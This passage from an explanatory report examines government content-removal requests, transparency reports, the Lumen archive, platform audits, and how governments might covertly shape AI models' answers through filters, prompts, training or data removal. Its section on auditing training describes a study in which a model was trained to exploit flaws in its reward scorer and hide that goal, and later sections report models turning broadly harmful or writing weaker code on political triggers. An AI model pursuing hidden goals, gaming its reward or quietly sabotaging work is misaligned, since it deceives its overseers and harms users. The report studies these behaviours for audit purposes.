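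Automattic's figures for Tumblr suggest how many removals a transparency report can leave out. Of 171 government requests, Automattic removed content under its own policies in 85% (roughly 145) and solely because of the government's demand in 4% (about 7). A company that reported only the second group would have omitted the first entirely. Tumblr is a small site, and the proportions on Facebook may be quite different. These figures are available only because Automattic counts both groups, as it also does for its other blogging service in *Government Takedown Demands*.

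### Informal contact and missing orders

Counts also depend on someone recognising a request, which is hard when a minister only expresses disappointment to the company's local manager. Google counts requests to review content under its own policies, but an official still has to identify the content. None of the main counts has a category for a conversation after which a company quietly changes its own rules.

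Transparency reports omit most of the detail of even the requests they count. Google's staff assign each request a category such as defamation, but Google says that governments cite defamation, privacy and even copyright law to try to remove political speech. A reader who sees 2,072 defamation requests therefore cannot tell how many protected private people from lies rather than politicians from criticism. Readers would need the text of the orders to tell, which is why Twitter used to send copies of requests to Lumen, a public archive.

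Some governments prevent companies from publishing the text of their orders. When India ordered X to withhold accounts and posts in February 2024, X said that it disagreed and would comply only within India, and that legal restrictions prevented it from publishing the order's text (The Washington Times, 2024). In August 2026, after Musk said that government-required censorship was "now clearly visible", an Indian official replied that the government keeps one type of blocking order confidential. The official also said that X would have to follow Indian law, according to The New Indian Express' *X will have to comply with Indian law* (2026).

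### What the Oversight Board asked Meta to change

The Oversight Board has tried to close some of these gaps in three cases. *Shared Al Jazeera Post* was about a news item on a threat from the armed wing of Hamas. *UK Drill Music* was about the video that London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review. *Öcalan's Isolation* was about a post on the imprisonment of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party.

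In the first two cases, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta set up a formal, transparent process for receiving and answering all government requests to remove content. In the Öcalan case, it asked Meta to publish separate counts of government requests that cite the Community Standards and those that cite national law. It also asked Meta to tell users exactly why it had removed their content, including whether a government had requested the removal.

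Meta has to respond to such recommendations but can reject them. It has now made some of the process public, and *How we assess reports of content violating local law* includes a diagram of how a government request moves through the company. According to the same page, Meta also omits advertisements and Marketplace posts from its count.

Meta answered the Board's call for separate figures by saying that it had expanded its reports under the Digital Services Act. These reports give the number of requests from EU member states to act on content that breaks either the Community Standards or local law, broken down by country and type of violation. They provide the information the Board wanted, but only for the EU. Because Britain has left the EU, a request from the Metropolitan Police like the one in the drill case would still not appear.

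Meta went further on user notice, and the Board considers that Meta carried out its recommendation on this in 2024. Meta now usually tells users which state authority requested a restriction and in which country it applies. It makes exceptions for Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Hong Kong, India and Mexico, mainly because of legal obligations and regulatory considerations. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* states that the rate at which Facebook notified users about removals after formal government reports rose by 9% in a year.

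These notices help the person best placed to object. A user who learns that a ministry requested the restriction can complain, go to court or tell a journalist without waiting six months for aggregate figures. But Meta describes them as notices about formal reports, so a user whose post disappeared after an informal call may never learn about the call.

### Reports as public relations

Critics say voluntary reporting mainly serves the company's reputation. The company decides what to count, which examples to publish and how to describe its own conduct. A report full of foreign governments' demands makes the company look like a defender of free speech, and a large total can make it look open even when most of the items counted are gambling posts. The two years missing from X's reporting support the criticism, because they show how easily a company can stop reporting when its owner or priorities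 change.

Defenders of the reports can answer that a selfish motive does not make the information false or useless. Meta gained little praise by admitting that it had restricted 91 Saudi items that did not break its rules, and X's report gave newspapers a compliance rate that embarrassed the company's owner. Concern for reputation may even be how the reports do some good, since a company that expects to publish its response has a reason to refuse the worst demands. Without the reports, the public would often learn nothing, because governments publish so little themselves.

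The defence is convincing for what the reports disclose but much weaker for what they omit. A company worried about its image has the least reason to disclose that it gave in to an informal request, and outsiders can't infer this from a table of formal requests. A legal duty to report can stop a company from skipping a year, but it must also specify what the company has to count.

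## What does the Lumen database add to company reports?

Lumen is a public archive of requests to remove material from the internet. A company's transparency report can include the number of demands India made in six months, but readers can sometimes use Lumen to find the wording of one of those demands, the ministry that sent it and the posts it covered.

According to Lumen's *About Us*, Wendy Seltzer founded the archive in 2002 as Chilling Effects, while she was a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. At first it collected notices sent under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that copyright owners use to get material taken down. It now also covers defamation, privacy, trademarks, court orders and government requests. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who helped conceive the project, says in Harvard Law School's *Shine On* that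 takedown requests have effects even when nobody goes to court, and that without a court case nobody could track them.

The Berkman Klein Center's *Lumen* still lists the archive as one of the center's projects, but Lumen has published a blog post titled "A New Home For Lumen", so the host may be changing. In mid-2025 the archive held about 43 million notices listing almost 10 billion web addresses, according to the investigative group Bellingcat. It held just over 18 million notices at the end of 2021, so it grew by roughly 7 million a year.

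Very few companies supply Lumen with government requests. Lumen's guide to its notices lists 25 past and present suppliers, 15 of which have stopped or paused. Google sends the most. Most of the other active suppliers, such as Vimeo and the Internet Archive, send only copyright notices. Google and Meta send government requests and court orders, and the web infrastructure company Cloudflare sends some court orders. Twitter, Automattic and the code-hosting site GitHub used to send government or court demands.

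### From a ministry to the archive

On 21 January 2023, India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting ordered Twitter to remove 50 tweets about *India: The Modi Question*. The BBC documentary criticised Narendra Modi's role in the 2002 Gujarat riots, in which more than 1,000 people died. The tweets included posts by members of the Indian parliament, journalists and news channels. Twitter hid the tweets in India and sent a copy of the order to Lumen, according to Lumen's *Notice in Lumen reveals Indian Government's attempt to remove references to BBC's documentary*.

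Before publishing a notice, Lumen removes email addresses, telephone numbers and identity numbers. It generally keeps the name of the person or organization whose rights are at issue, because a copyright notice without the complainant and the location of the material would be useless for research. With foreign court orders, it tries to follow the legal restrictions of the country concerned. The company that supplies a notice may already have removed other details. Google, for example, never passes on the names of people who complain of defamation.

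Casual visitors can search the archive but see shortened web addresses. To read a full notice, they must enter an email address, and Lumen limits each email address to one every 24 hours (Lumen, *Researchers*). People who plan to publish journalism, academic research or policy work can apply for wider access, including a bulk download tool. Adam Holland, Lumen's project manager, told a reporter that most people who ask for the Google data are academics, followed by journalists and campaign groups, and that policymakers rarely ask (Berkman Klein Center, 2022).

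A company that publishes a request on Lumen can direct affected users to it. According to X's *Removal Requests*, where the law allowed, the company notified account holders and published on Lumen the demands that had led it to withhold content. Google has linked to the archive since 2002, when it removed links to a website critical of the Church of Scientology. Someone who notices a missing search result can follow the link to the complaint.

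In April 2023 a BBC interviewer asked Elon Musk whether Twitter had taken down material about the documentary at the Indian government's request. Musk replied that he was "not aware of that particular situation", The Wire reports. The Indian order in Lumen answered the interviewer's question, which a count of Indian demands could not have done.

Researchers can also combine these texts with other records. *How Turkey silences journalists online* (2018), from the Committee to Protect Journalists, draws on court orders in Lumen and a list of more than 1,700 accounts that Twitter had withheld. Other researchers have studied who sends the requests. *Who Watches the Watchmen* (2019) describes two studies, of about 500,000 and 300,000 notices, which found that a small fraction of senders accounted for most of the notices.

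The European Union also has a database of individual cases, but it holds the platforms' explanations of their moderation decisions rather than the requests. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) used the dates in that database to measure how long illegal posts had stayed online. To learn how a ministry justified a demand, a researcher would still need the ministry's own text.

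### Twitter before and after its sale

The best-known use of Lumen's government requests is an April 2023 analysis by Rest of World, a non-profit publication on global technology. Twitter had stopped publishing its own reports by then, but its system for handling government requests was still automatically sending copies to Lumen, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Twitter is complying with more government demands under Elon Musk* (2023) explains. Rest of World used these copies to compare Twitter's responses before and after its sale to Musk. The table combines Rest of World's figures, as The Wire reports them, with those in Al Jazeera's *Twitter fulfilling more government censorship requests under Musk*. The approximate numbers are calculated from the published percentages.

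| | 12 months before the sale | From the sale on 27 October 2022 to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | About 890 | 971 |
| Twitter complied in full | 440 (50%) | 808 (83%) |
| Twitter complied in part | 377 (42%) | 154 (16%) |
| Twitter refused | 8 | 0 |
| No outcome recorded | About 60 | 9 |
| Largest sources | Turkey 27%, South Korea 21%, India 13% | Turkey 51%, Germany 26%, India 5% |

Most of the change was a shift from partial to full compliance. Even before the sale, Twitter had complied at least partly with 92% of the requests in this data.

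The figures don't show how much of the change Musk caused. Turkey and Germany made more than three-quarters of the later requests, and Germany had not been among the three largest sources before. If Twitter had always met German requests in full, a surge of them would have raised the overall compliance rate even if its policy had stayed the same. The number of requests was probably also rising before the sale. DT Next's *Twitter approved 83% of govt requests over content globally under Musk* cites 338 requests for October 2021 to April 2022, which leaves about 550 for the next six months.

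The requests in Lumen were also a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Twitter's own report for the first half of 2021 listed more than 43,000 legal demands and a compliance rate of 54%, far below the 92% in the Lumen data. Holland believed that Twitter sent Lumen everything it received, but X's description of its practice mentions only demands that led it to withhold content. If Twitter usually left out the demands it refused, the Lumen data would make it look more compliant than it was, both before and after the sale. Rest of World's figures also mix removal demands with demands for user data.

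The comparison is still good evidence that Twitter became more compliant, provided the company was consistent in how it chose what to send to Lumen. It is weaker evidence of how large the change was.

Twitter stopped sending copies to Lumen while Rest of World was working on the story. It had submitted more than 100 copyright claims a day on average until it stopped on 15 April 2023, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Abruptly Stops Reporting On Gov’t Requests*. Lumen announced that Twitter was reviewing its data-sharing policies. In May 2026, Lumen's guide still listed Twitter as not sending copies. Without new copies, nobody can repeat Rest of World's analysis for later years.

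### False claims and forged orders

Lumen keeps the text of each request, so outsiders can check whether the request is genuine. Berkman Klein Center's *Lumen database enables Wall Street Journal investigation* (2020) describes how the newspaper worked with Lumen in 2020 to look for false copyright claims sent to Google. Google restored about 52,000 links afterwards, according to Harvard Law School. Google's count of copyright requests would not have revealed the problem, because it includes false claims along with real ones.

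Lumen found almost 34,000 notices from June 2019 to January 2022 that looked like part of an organised attempt to abuse copyright law. One common trick is to copy a news article onto another site, backdate the copy, and then report the original as infringing. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a more recent false notice that briefly suppressed an article about a company selling search-engine optimisation.

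People forge government documents too. Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices* reports that the law professor Eugene Volokh used Lumen to find falsified court orders. If a forged order fooled Google's staff, the company would count it as a government request. Holland warned that companies might have to spend much more on checking orders or accept more wrong decisions.

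More recent research linked to Lumen has moved further from government censorship. In a February 2025 paper listed by the Berkman Klein Center, Eric Gilbert and coauthors argue that copyright law works poorly for people trying to remove intimate images published without their consent, and that these people need new laws to speed up removal.

### What the archive leaves out

Lumen cannot require companies to send it anything, and for government requests it now depends mainly on Google and Meta. Meta sends only some of the orders it receives. It plans to publish each with a summary of its response, but it withholds orders if publishing them would endanger someone or break the law.

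Google may send Lumen copies of the notices it receives "when legally able", but it does not share court orders attached to notices from the EU. For some requests that Google cannot share, Lumen publishes a placeholder, which records that a request exists but not its contents. Lumen has placeholders for Germany, France, Britain and Canada, among others.

An entry in Lumen does not prove that anything was removed. Google sends Lumen a copy of a request whether or not it removes the material, and some other contributors do not report what they did. Lumen does not check whether a request is valid or who really sent it.

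Publishing a request can also harm the people it was meant to protect, because the full notice shows readers where to find the disputed material. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, complained that Lumen was giving the public a huge list of links to pirated works. The harm can be much worse when the link leads to an intimate image or a false accusation. This is one reason to shorten the web addresses, and Lumen may show the most sensitive ones only to affiliated researchers.

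But these limits also keep out some people who want to investigate abuse. *Lumen’s Quiet Veto on DMCA Abuse Investigations*, published by Hacking But Legal, describes how its author was refused bulk access in February 2026, and argues that an archive created to expose censorship should not decide who may study it closely. Lumen's limits seem reasonable for intimate images, but they are harder to justify for a ministry's order against a newspaper, where the public interest in the text is greater and the web address usually leads only to an article.

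### Requests about AI answers

There is no clear evidence that Lumen already receives requests about AI answers. Lumen does not list OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI as suppliers of requests. Gemini is missing from its list of Google products, but that list is incomplete, so Google may have sent Lumen a request about Gemini.

The Turkish court orders against Grok's posts are the kind of document Lumen collects, but X had stopped sending it copies more than two years before the July 2025 order.

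Much of Lumen's method would work for a behaviour request, which has a sender, a date and usually a text. A company could forward a copy, and the archive could remove personal details and publish the rest. Readers could then see whether officials had asked a developer to correct a false statement about a king or to stop its model from criticising him. Those two requests would look the same in a table of counts. If the law kept the text secret, a placeholder could at least record that the request existed. If a request came by telephone, someone at the company would first have to write it down.

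The Indian order identified tweets by web address, so someone who had the full order could open each of the 50 tweets from inside and outside India and see which ones Twitter had hidden. If a government asks a developer to stop its model from criticising a king, there is no equivalent page to check. A tester could compare the model's answers before and after the date of the request, but the developer may have changed many other things in between. An archive of such requests would therefore have to rely much more on the company's own account of what it did.

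A published request that contains no address is also less likely to lead readers to harmful material. The exception is a request to close a gap in a model's safeguards, such as the one reported in Fable 5. Its text could show people how to get around the safeguards, so the archive might have to delay publication until the developer fixed the gap.

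## What have independent audits achieved, and could they cover AI training?

A company that publishes a transparency report or sends copies of requests to Lumen decides what to include. In an audit, someone outside the company checks whether its disclosures are true and complete.

An auditor can check whether a report is accurate by comparing a sample of its requests with the original letters and the company's replies. This cannot reveal requests the company left out. To find those, the auditor has to start from letters, emails and meeting notes and look for each request in the report.

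### The Global Network Initiative's assessments

Companies that join the Global Network Initiative promise to protect free expression and privacy when governments ask them to remove content or hand over data. Every two to three years, an outside assessor examines how well each company has kept that promise. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) sets out the process:

1. The initiative accredits and trains a pool of assessors. The company picks one, negotiates the fee and pays it.
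2. The assessor reviews the company's procedures using a standard list of questions. One asks whether company policy requires detailed records of all government requests. Another asks what the company does when a government won't put a demand in writing.
3. The company and the assessor agree on cases to study in depth, usually eight. About four should concern specific government requests. Members from outside industry can suggest cases, and the assessor must explain why any of their suggestions were not used.
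4. The assessor reads original documents and interviews the staff who handled each case. The company may write the first draft of most of the report, but the assessor must verify it and is responsible for the content.
5. The company reviews the draft twice. It can correct errors and remove confidential information.
6. A task force of members questions the company and the assessor and makes an initial decision. The initiative's Board makes the final one.

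The Board decides whether the company is making "a good faith effort" to follow the principles and is improving over time. It does not rule on each request. If the company falls short, the Board can demand a correction plan, place the company under a special review of 120 days or longer, and eventually expel it.

The assessor's access is the main strength of this process, because neither Lumen nor a reader of a transparency report can interview the employee who answered a ministry's letter. But eight cases are far too few to check whether a company's records of government requests are accurate. If 5% of the records were wrong, an assessor who checked eight at random would have about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of finding no errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the assessor would need to check 59 records.

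The initiative's cases aren't a random sample either, because participants look for difficult and instructive ones. Such cases can show how a company handles a hard demand, but not how often it goes wrong. The Global Network Initiative accepts in its *Assessment FAQ* that it cannot determine whether a company acted appropriately on each of the thousands of requests the company receives every year.

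### What the assessments have produced

The first round of assessments, in 2013 and 2014, covered Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. It found all three in compliance, according to Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*. This could mean that all three behaved well, or that "good faith" is an easy standard to meet.

The clearest benefit to the public came from Facebook. Perault, then the company's director of policy development, wrote that the assessment had helped Facebook see the value of publishing detailed examples of government requests. Facebook published its first four in April 2016. Meta still publishes such examples, and one revealed that Vietnam had demanded that Threads show posts about a traffic incident to fewer people. Perault's explanation is a company's account of its own motives, but readers can verify that Facebook began publishing the examples.

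The public sees much less than the assessor does. The initiative's annual report gives the Board's decision on each company, along with general lessons and examples of requests. A company can keep any non-public information out of the report. Each company then has six months to tell the public about its result, in any format.

The results also arrive slowly. For companies undergoing their first assessment in the current round, the period under review ended in June 2024. Aung (2025) wrote in *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* that the initiative would publish the round's results in its annual reports for 2025 and 2026. The first of these reports came out on 4 November 2026 (Anjum 2026, *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report*), more than two years after the review period ended.

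### Secrecy and company influence

Several members have left the initiative over these problems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, resigned in 2013 after leaks about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) wrote that member companies could not talk about the secret orders they had received from the US government. An assessor can't study a case that the company is forbidden to discuss. The initiative now requires assessors to state whether they had enough information, which at least warns readers of the full report.

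The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also withdrew in 2016. In *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), it accused the initiative's Board of retreating from its commitment to examine whether companies complied. The centre also thought that an annual budget of well under $1 million was too small for the job. The initiative's income had grown to about $1.3 million by 2024. Human Rights in China, a founding member, resigned in July 2016, and *HRIC Resigns Global Network Initiative Membership* (2016) stressed the need for rigorous accountability.

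Companies influence most stages of the assessment. They choose and pay the assessor, help select the cases and decide what to remove from the report. Paying the assessor is not unusual, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances. To limit the conflict of interest, the initiative bars assessors from working for the company, or advising it on the initiative's principles, for 12 months after the assessment.

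Companies also sit on the Board that makes the final decision. According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Annual Report 2024*, six of the Board's 14 members that year came from companies, and all six companies were due for assessment in the current round. These members were a minority, but they were helping to judge a process that their own companies would go through.

The Global Network Initiative replies that secrecy makes the assessments possible, because companies share internal documents and sensitive cases expecting them to stay private. Its *Assessment Reports* also say that it combines cases and removes some names so that companies can keep resisting excessive demands. This is plausible, since a ministry that quietly agreed to narrow an order at a company's request might be less flexible once the case became public.

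Until 2024 only the initiative's Board members could review the assessments, but now any member organisation that accepts the training and confidentiality rules can join the review committee. This brings in more expertise, but the public still doesn't see the reports. Secrecy is much easier to justify for the details of a dispute with a government than for basic facts, such as whether a company's internal log matched its published count.

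### Compulsory audits in the European Union

European law gives auditors of the largest platforms and search engines stronger powers. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor then gives an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative.

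The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but it must send regulators the complete report and explain what it removed. In the Global Network Initiative's process, by contrast, the company can remove material before the Board reads the report.

If auditors cannot check something or reach an opinion on it, they must explain why. Such a disclaimer leaves a gap in the audit and doesn't mean that the company passed.

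The compulsory audits cover the duties in the third chapter of the Act. These include the duty to publish the number of orders received from member states, so an auditor has to examine that figure. But the rules on how a company should respond to an order are in the second chapter, which the audits don't cover, so an auditor could confirm that a platform had correctly counted 40 orders without judging how it handled any of them.

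Research on another part of the Act shows that compulsory figures need checking, even when they are reported in a common format. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted to the EU's database of moderation decisions in its first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. A large share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. The study did not measure errors in counts of government orders.

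### ChatGPT search

ChatGPT now falls under these rules. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of about 185.6 million monthly users for ChatGPT search in the six months to 30 September 2026, more than four times the threshold.

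The additional duties, including the audits, apply from January 2027. The first platforms under the Act had about a year after their duties began to complete an audit, so OpenAI's first audit may not be finished until early 2028. The audit will have to cover OpenAI's count of government orders, which was zero for 2025.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the user figure and the new duties concern the search function, but many people use ChatGPT without searching the web. The law also requires OpenAI to assess risks from "related systems", and they think the chat function could qualify as one.

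Even if it does not, Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the risk assessment lets regulators examine the model more broadly, because choices about training data affect the information users receive. OpenAI must assess risks that include harm to fundamental rights and elections. On this reading, an auditor could ask whether OpenAI had considered the risk that a government might influence ChatGPT's training. But OpenAI could assess that risk in general terms without listing any actual government requests.

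Approved outside researchers will also be able to ask OpenAI for internal data to study these risks. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, is already using the same right to study how Google's AI summaries affect news sites. Researchers could use the right to look for government influence if they could show that the data would help them understand one of the risks in the law.

### Outside assessors at AI companies

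The Global Network Initiative recommends that AI companies keep records of government interventions and that its assessments cover AI services "where relevant". Google, Meta and Microsoft are listed for assessment in the current round, so the initiative could examine government requests about their chatbots without creating a new system. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not listed.

Some AI companies have instead given outside assessors access for other purposes. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

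Even narrow redactions can remove a lot of useful evidence. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, an estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Training records that show how a developer responded to a ministry's letter might contain such secrets, though the letter itself rarely would.

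OpenAI announced agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) with four assessors that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Illinois passed the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under voluntary commitments to the White House.

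| Arrangement | Who checks | Does the law require it? | Would it cover government requests about answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | No | Unclear, as METR's November assessment concerned the pace of AI progress |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Four organisations | No | Only if OpenAI and an assessor agree to include them |
| Illinois law, audits from 2028 | An independent auditor, every year | Yes | Probably not, as the law is about the safety of advanced models |
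| White House commitments | Auditors hired by six companies | No | Not settled, as standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 |

The US government oversees the White House commitments through a task force, but it also bought models under the "woke AI" conditions and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It may not want auditors to look for its own influence, and its guidance for federal buyers doesn't cover that influence either.

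### What an auditor of training would need

None of these arrangements was set up to find government influence on a model's answers, but METR's access at Anthropic is close to what that would require. Suppose an official calls a developer in March and asks it to stop its model from criticising a king. In April the developer adds 30 training examples in which the model politely declines to criticise him. An auditor who arrives in December would need several kinds of evidence to connect the call to the model's answers.

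The auditor would naturally start with the developer's log of government requests, and would check whether it is complete by comparing it with messages from government addresses, the calendars of staff who meet officials, and contracts with public bodies. OpenAI has made its online portal the official contact point for EU authorities, so the portal's records would be useful for formal demands from Europe, but they would not include the call in March.

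Interviews could fill some of that gap. The auditor should talk to the employee who took the call and to the people who wrote the training examples, who may have heard only that criticism of the king was a "legal risk". Unless someone remembers where that concern came from, the developer's records could make a government's request look like the company's own idea. Employees would also need protection from retaliation, since they might be contradicting their employer.

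The auditor would then look for changes to the model by comparing earlier and later versions of the training examples, the instructions to people who rate answers, the rules for filtering training text, the behaviour document and the system prompt. Each change should have a date, an author and a reason. If the developer had overwritten its old files, even an auditor with full access could not reconstruct what happened.

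Finally, the auditor could test the saved versions of the model from before and after April with the same questions. The questions should cover other monarchs too, because a general increase in caution would affect answers about all of them. Inside the company, the auditor could also test the model with every filter switched off.

The developer could check whether the 30 examples caused a difference by repeating that stage of post-training without them and comparing the results. This might be affordable for a short training run, but repeating the pre-training of a leading model to test one change to its data would be far too expensive.

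An auditor needs the documents, such as emails, to learn why the developer made the change, and the tests to avoid reporting a request that had no effect on the answers.

### Finding a change that nobody recorded

If the records are missing, an auditor may have to search the model itself for signs of a hidden purpose. AI safety researchers have practised this on models they trained for the exercise. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams who did not know about this goal to investigate the model.

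Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden goal, using methods that included searching the data and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only query the model, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find it. One exercise with four teams can't give a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that access to the model and its data matters a great deal.

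An auditor looking for government influence would have an easier task than the teams did in one respect. The teams had to consider almost any kind of bad behaviour, but the auditor could start with subjects governments are known to care about, such as protests, borders and heads of state.

A real audit would be harder in other respects. The teams knew they were taking part in an exercise, so they had good reason to keep searching. A real auditor may be examining a model that no government has influenced, and would have to decide when to stop. The evidence may also be small. Thirty examples were enough in the experiment by Naseh and colleagues, and a commercial developer's training data is vastly larger than theirs. An example that teaches a model to avoid insulting a king may look like one that teaches it to be polite.

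So an auditor who finds no hidden purpose has not shown that there is none. The strength of this evidence depends on what the developer let the auditor examine, and an audit report would have to describe that access for readers to judge the finding.

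## Why is influence on training harder to report than a takedown?

When a government asks a platform to take down posts, the platform can list them and record what it did with each one. A developer that changes a model at a government's request has no such list. The following hypothetical example uses methods that developers already have.

In 1991 soldiers fired on a crowd in a place called Copper Square and killed about 200 people. A developer's model calls this a massacre, as most historians do. The information ministry of the country where it happened asks the developer to make the model stop using that word. The developer agrees, and it could comply in four ways:

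1. **Output filter.** A separate program checks every answer sent to users in that country and blocks any that calls Copper Square a massacre.
2. **System prompt.** The developer offers a national version of its chatbot, with a standing instruction to call the event an incident.
3. **Post-training.** Staff write a few hundred sample answers that use the word "incident", and the developer trains the model on them.
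4. **Removal of documents.** Before pre-training its next model, the developer deletes every document that calls the event a massacre.

| Method | Who gets different answers | Spread to other subjects | How to undo it | Record it leaves | What an outside test would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Users in one country | Little, apart from answers blocked by mistake | Switch it off | The rule, and a log of each blocked answer | Answers that differ by location or vanish halfway |
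| System prompt | Users of the national version | Some, if the model applies the instruction too broadly | Delete the instruction | Dated versions of the prompt | A national and a global version that disagree |
| Post-training | Users in every country | Possibly wide, and hard to predict | Train again, or go back to an older version | Sample answers, mixed in with many others | A change between two versions, but not the reason |
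| Removal of documents | Users in every country | Some loss of knowledge about related subjects | Train on the missing text, or start again | The filter's rules, and a list of deleted documents if the developer kept one | Vague, one-sided or false answers that look like ordinary ignorance |

The filter most resembles a takedown because it blocks individual answers, and software can count the blocked answers. Outsiders can sometimes see this happen. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe how Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

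A system prompt is just as easy to change, but its effects are less predictable. After xAI instructed Grok to be more "politically incorrect", Grok also produced antisemitic answers and praised Hitler. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That seems to rule out this method for ChatGPT, but post-training would have to fall under the company's other rules.

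A national version can also involve training. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports that the version planned for the United Arab Emirates would be fine-tuned and might restrict some content. A person who worked on the project said the country hoped the chatbot would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would still offer the global version there, adapted to local law, so a tester could compare the two.

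### How a few sample answers can affect others

The ministry wants to change one word about one event. Experiments on narrow training suggest that the third method might change much more.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazi ideology or claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did this. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

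When the researchers used the same flawed code but had the user ask for it, for instance for a security lesson, the model did not become broadly harmful, so the code alone was not the cause. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers. If they are right, sample answers that call Copper Square an incident "because the law requires it" might have different side effects from ones that present the word as true.

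Insecure code is an extreme case, but the effects of political training can spread too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and Wu (2025) found that training a model on one political topic also changed its position on unrelated ones. They traced part of this to neurons (small units of the network) that affect the model's stance on many topics. Holding some of these neurons back during training reduced the spread by an average of only 20%.

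Training on non-political examples can also change a model's political answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two copies of a Qwen model, one trained to support coastal American sports teams and the other to support Southern ones. The researchers asked for ratings from 0 to 9 on nine political questions they had chosen in advance. The original model gave a single rating at least 95% probability on eight of the nine questions. The trained copies' ratings were much less certain, and some changed significantly. The test was small, with nine questions and versions of only one model, but it shows how hard it is to predict where the effects of training will appear.

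So a model trained to play down Copper Square might also become more deferential to that government on other subjects, or avoid the word "massacre" for events in other countries. In the earlier experiment with 30 censored answers about Taiwan, the censorship similarly spread to other sensitive Chinese topics.

DeepSeek-R1, a model that people already use, may be an example. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, by the computer security company CrowdStrike, reports that the model wrote significantly less secure code when the request mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that CrowdStrike ran 50 coding tasks in 121 versions, five times each, for a total of 30,250 tests. Such mentions could make insecure code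 about 50% more likely. This could be an accidental result of political training, since a government has no obvious reason to ask for bad code, but the test measured only the outputs, so it cannot show the cause.

Developers may be able to limit the spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports experiments that taught two models four behaviours, each under a fixed system prompt. The behaviours spread less when the character described in the prompt was further from the model's usual one, and when the training also preserved the model's usual behaviour. A developer could therefore teach the word "incident" only under the national version's prompt. That should partly protect users elsewhere, but the developer would still have to test whether the word spread to other versions.

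### What removing documents does to a model

Two sets of experiments show how much ability a model loses when its developer filters the training text. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter deleted every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, or 8.42% of the pre-training documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of knowledge about biological threats, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

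Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training. The fourth method would therefore add little computation for a developer that was about to train a new model anyway, but a developer that had just finished would need an enormous amount because it would have to train the model again.

Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed medicine from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They either deleted whole documents or removed only the medical words and phrases within them. When they deleted documents, an unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model on medical text with about a thirtieth of the computing power. When they removed only words and phrases, it needed less than one seven-thousandth. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions. Removing words and phrases also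 slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, which the researchers had wanted to keep.

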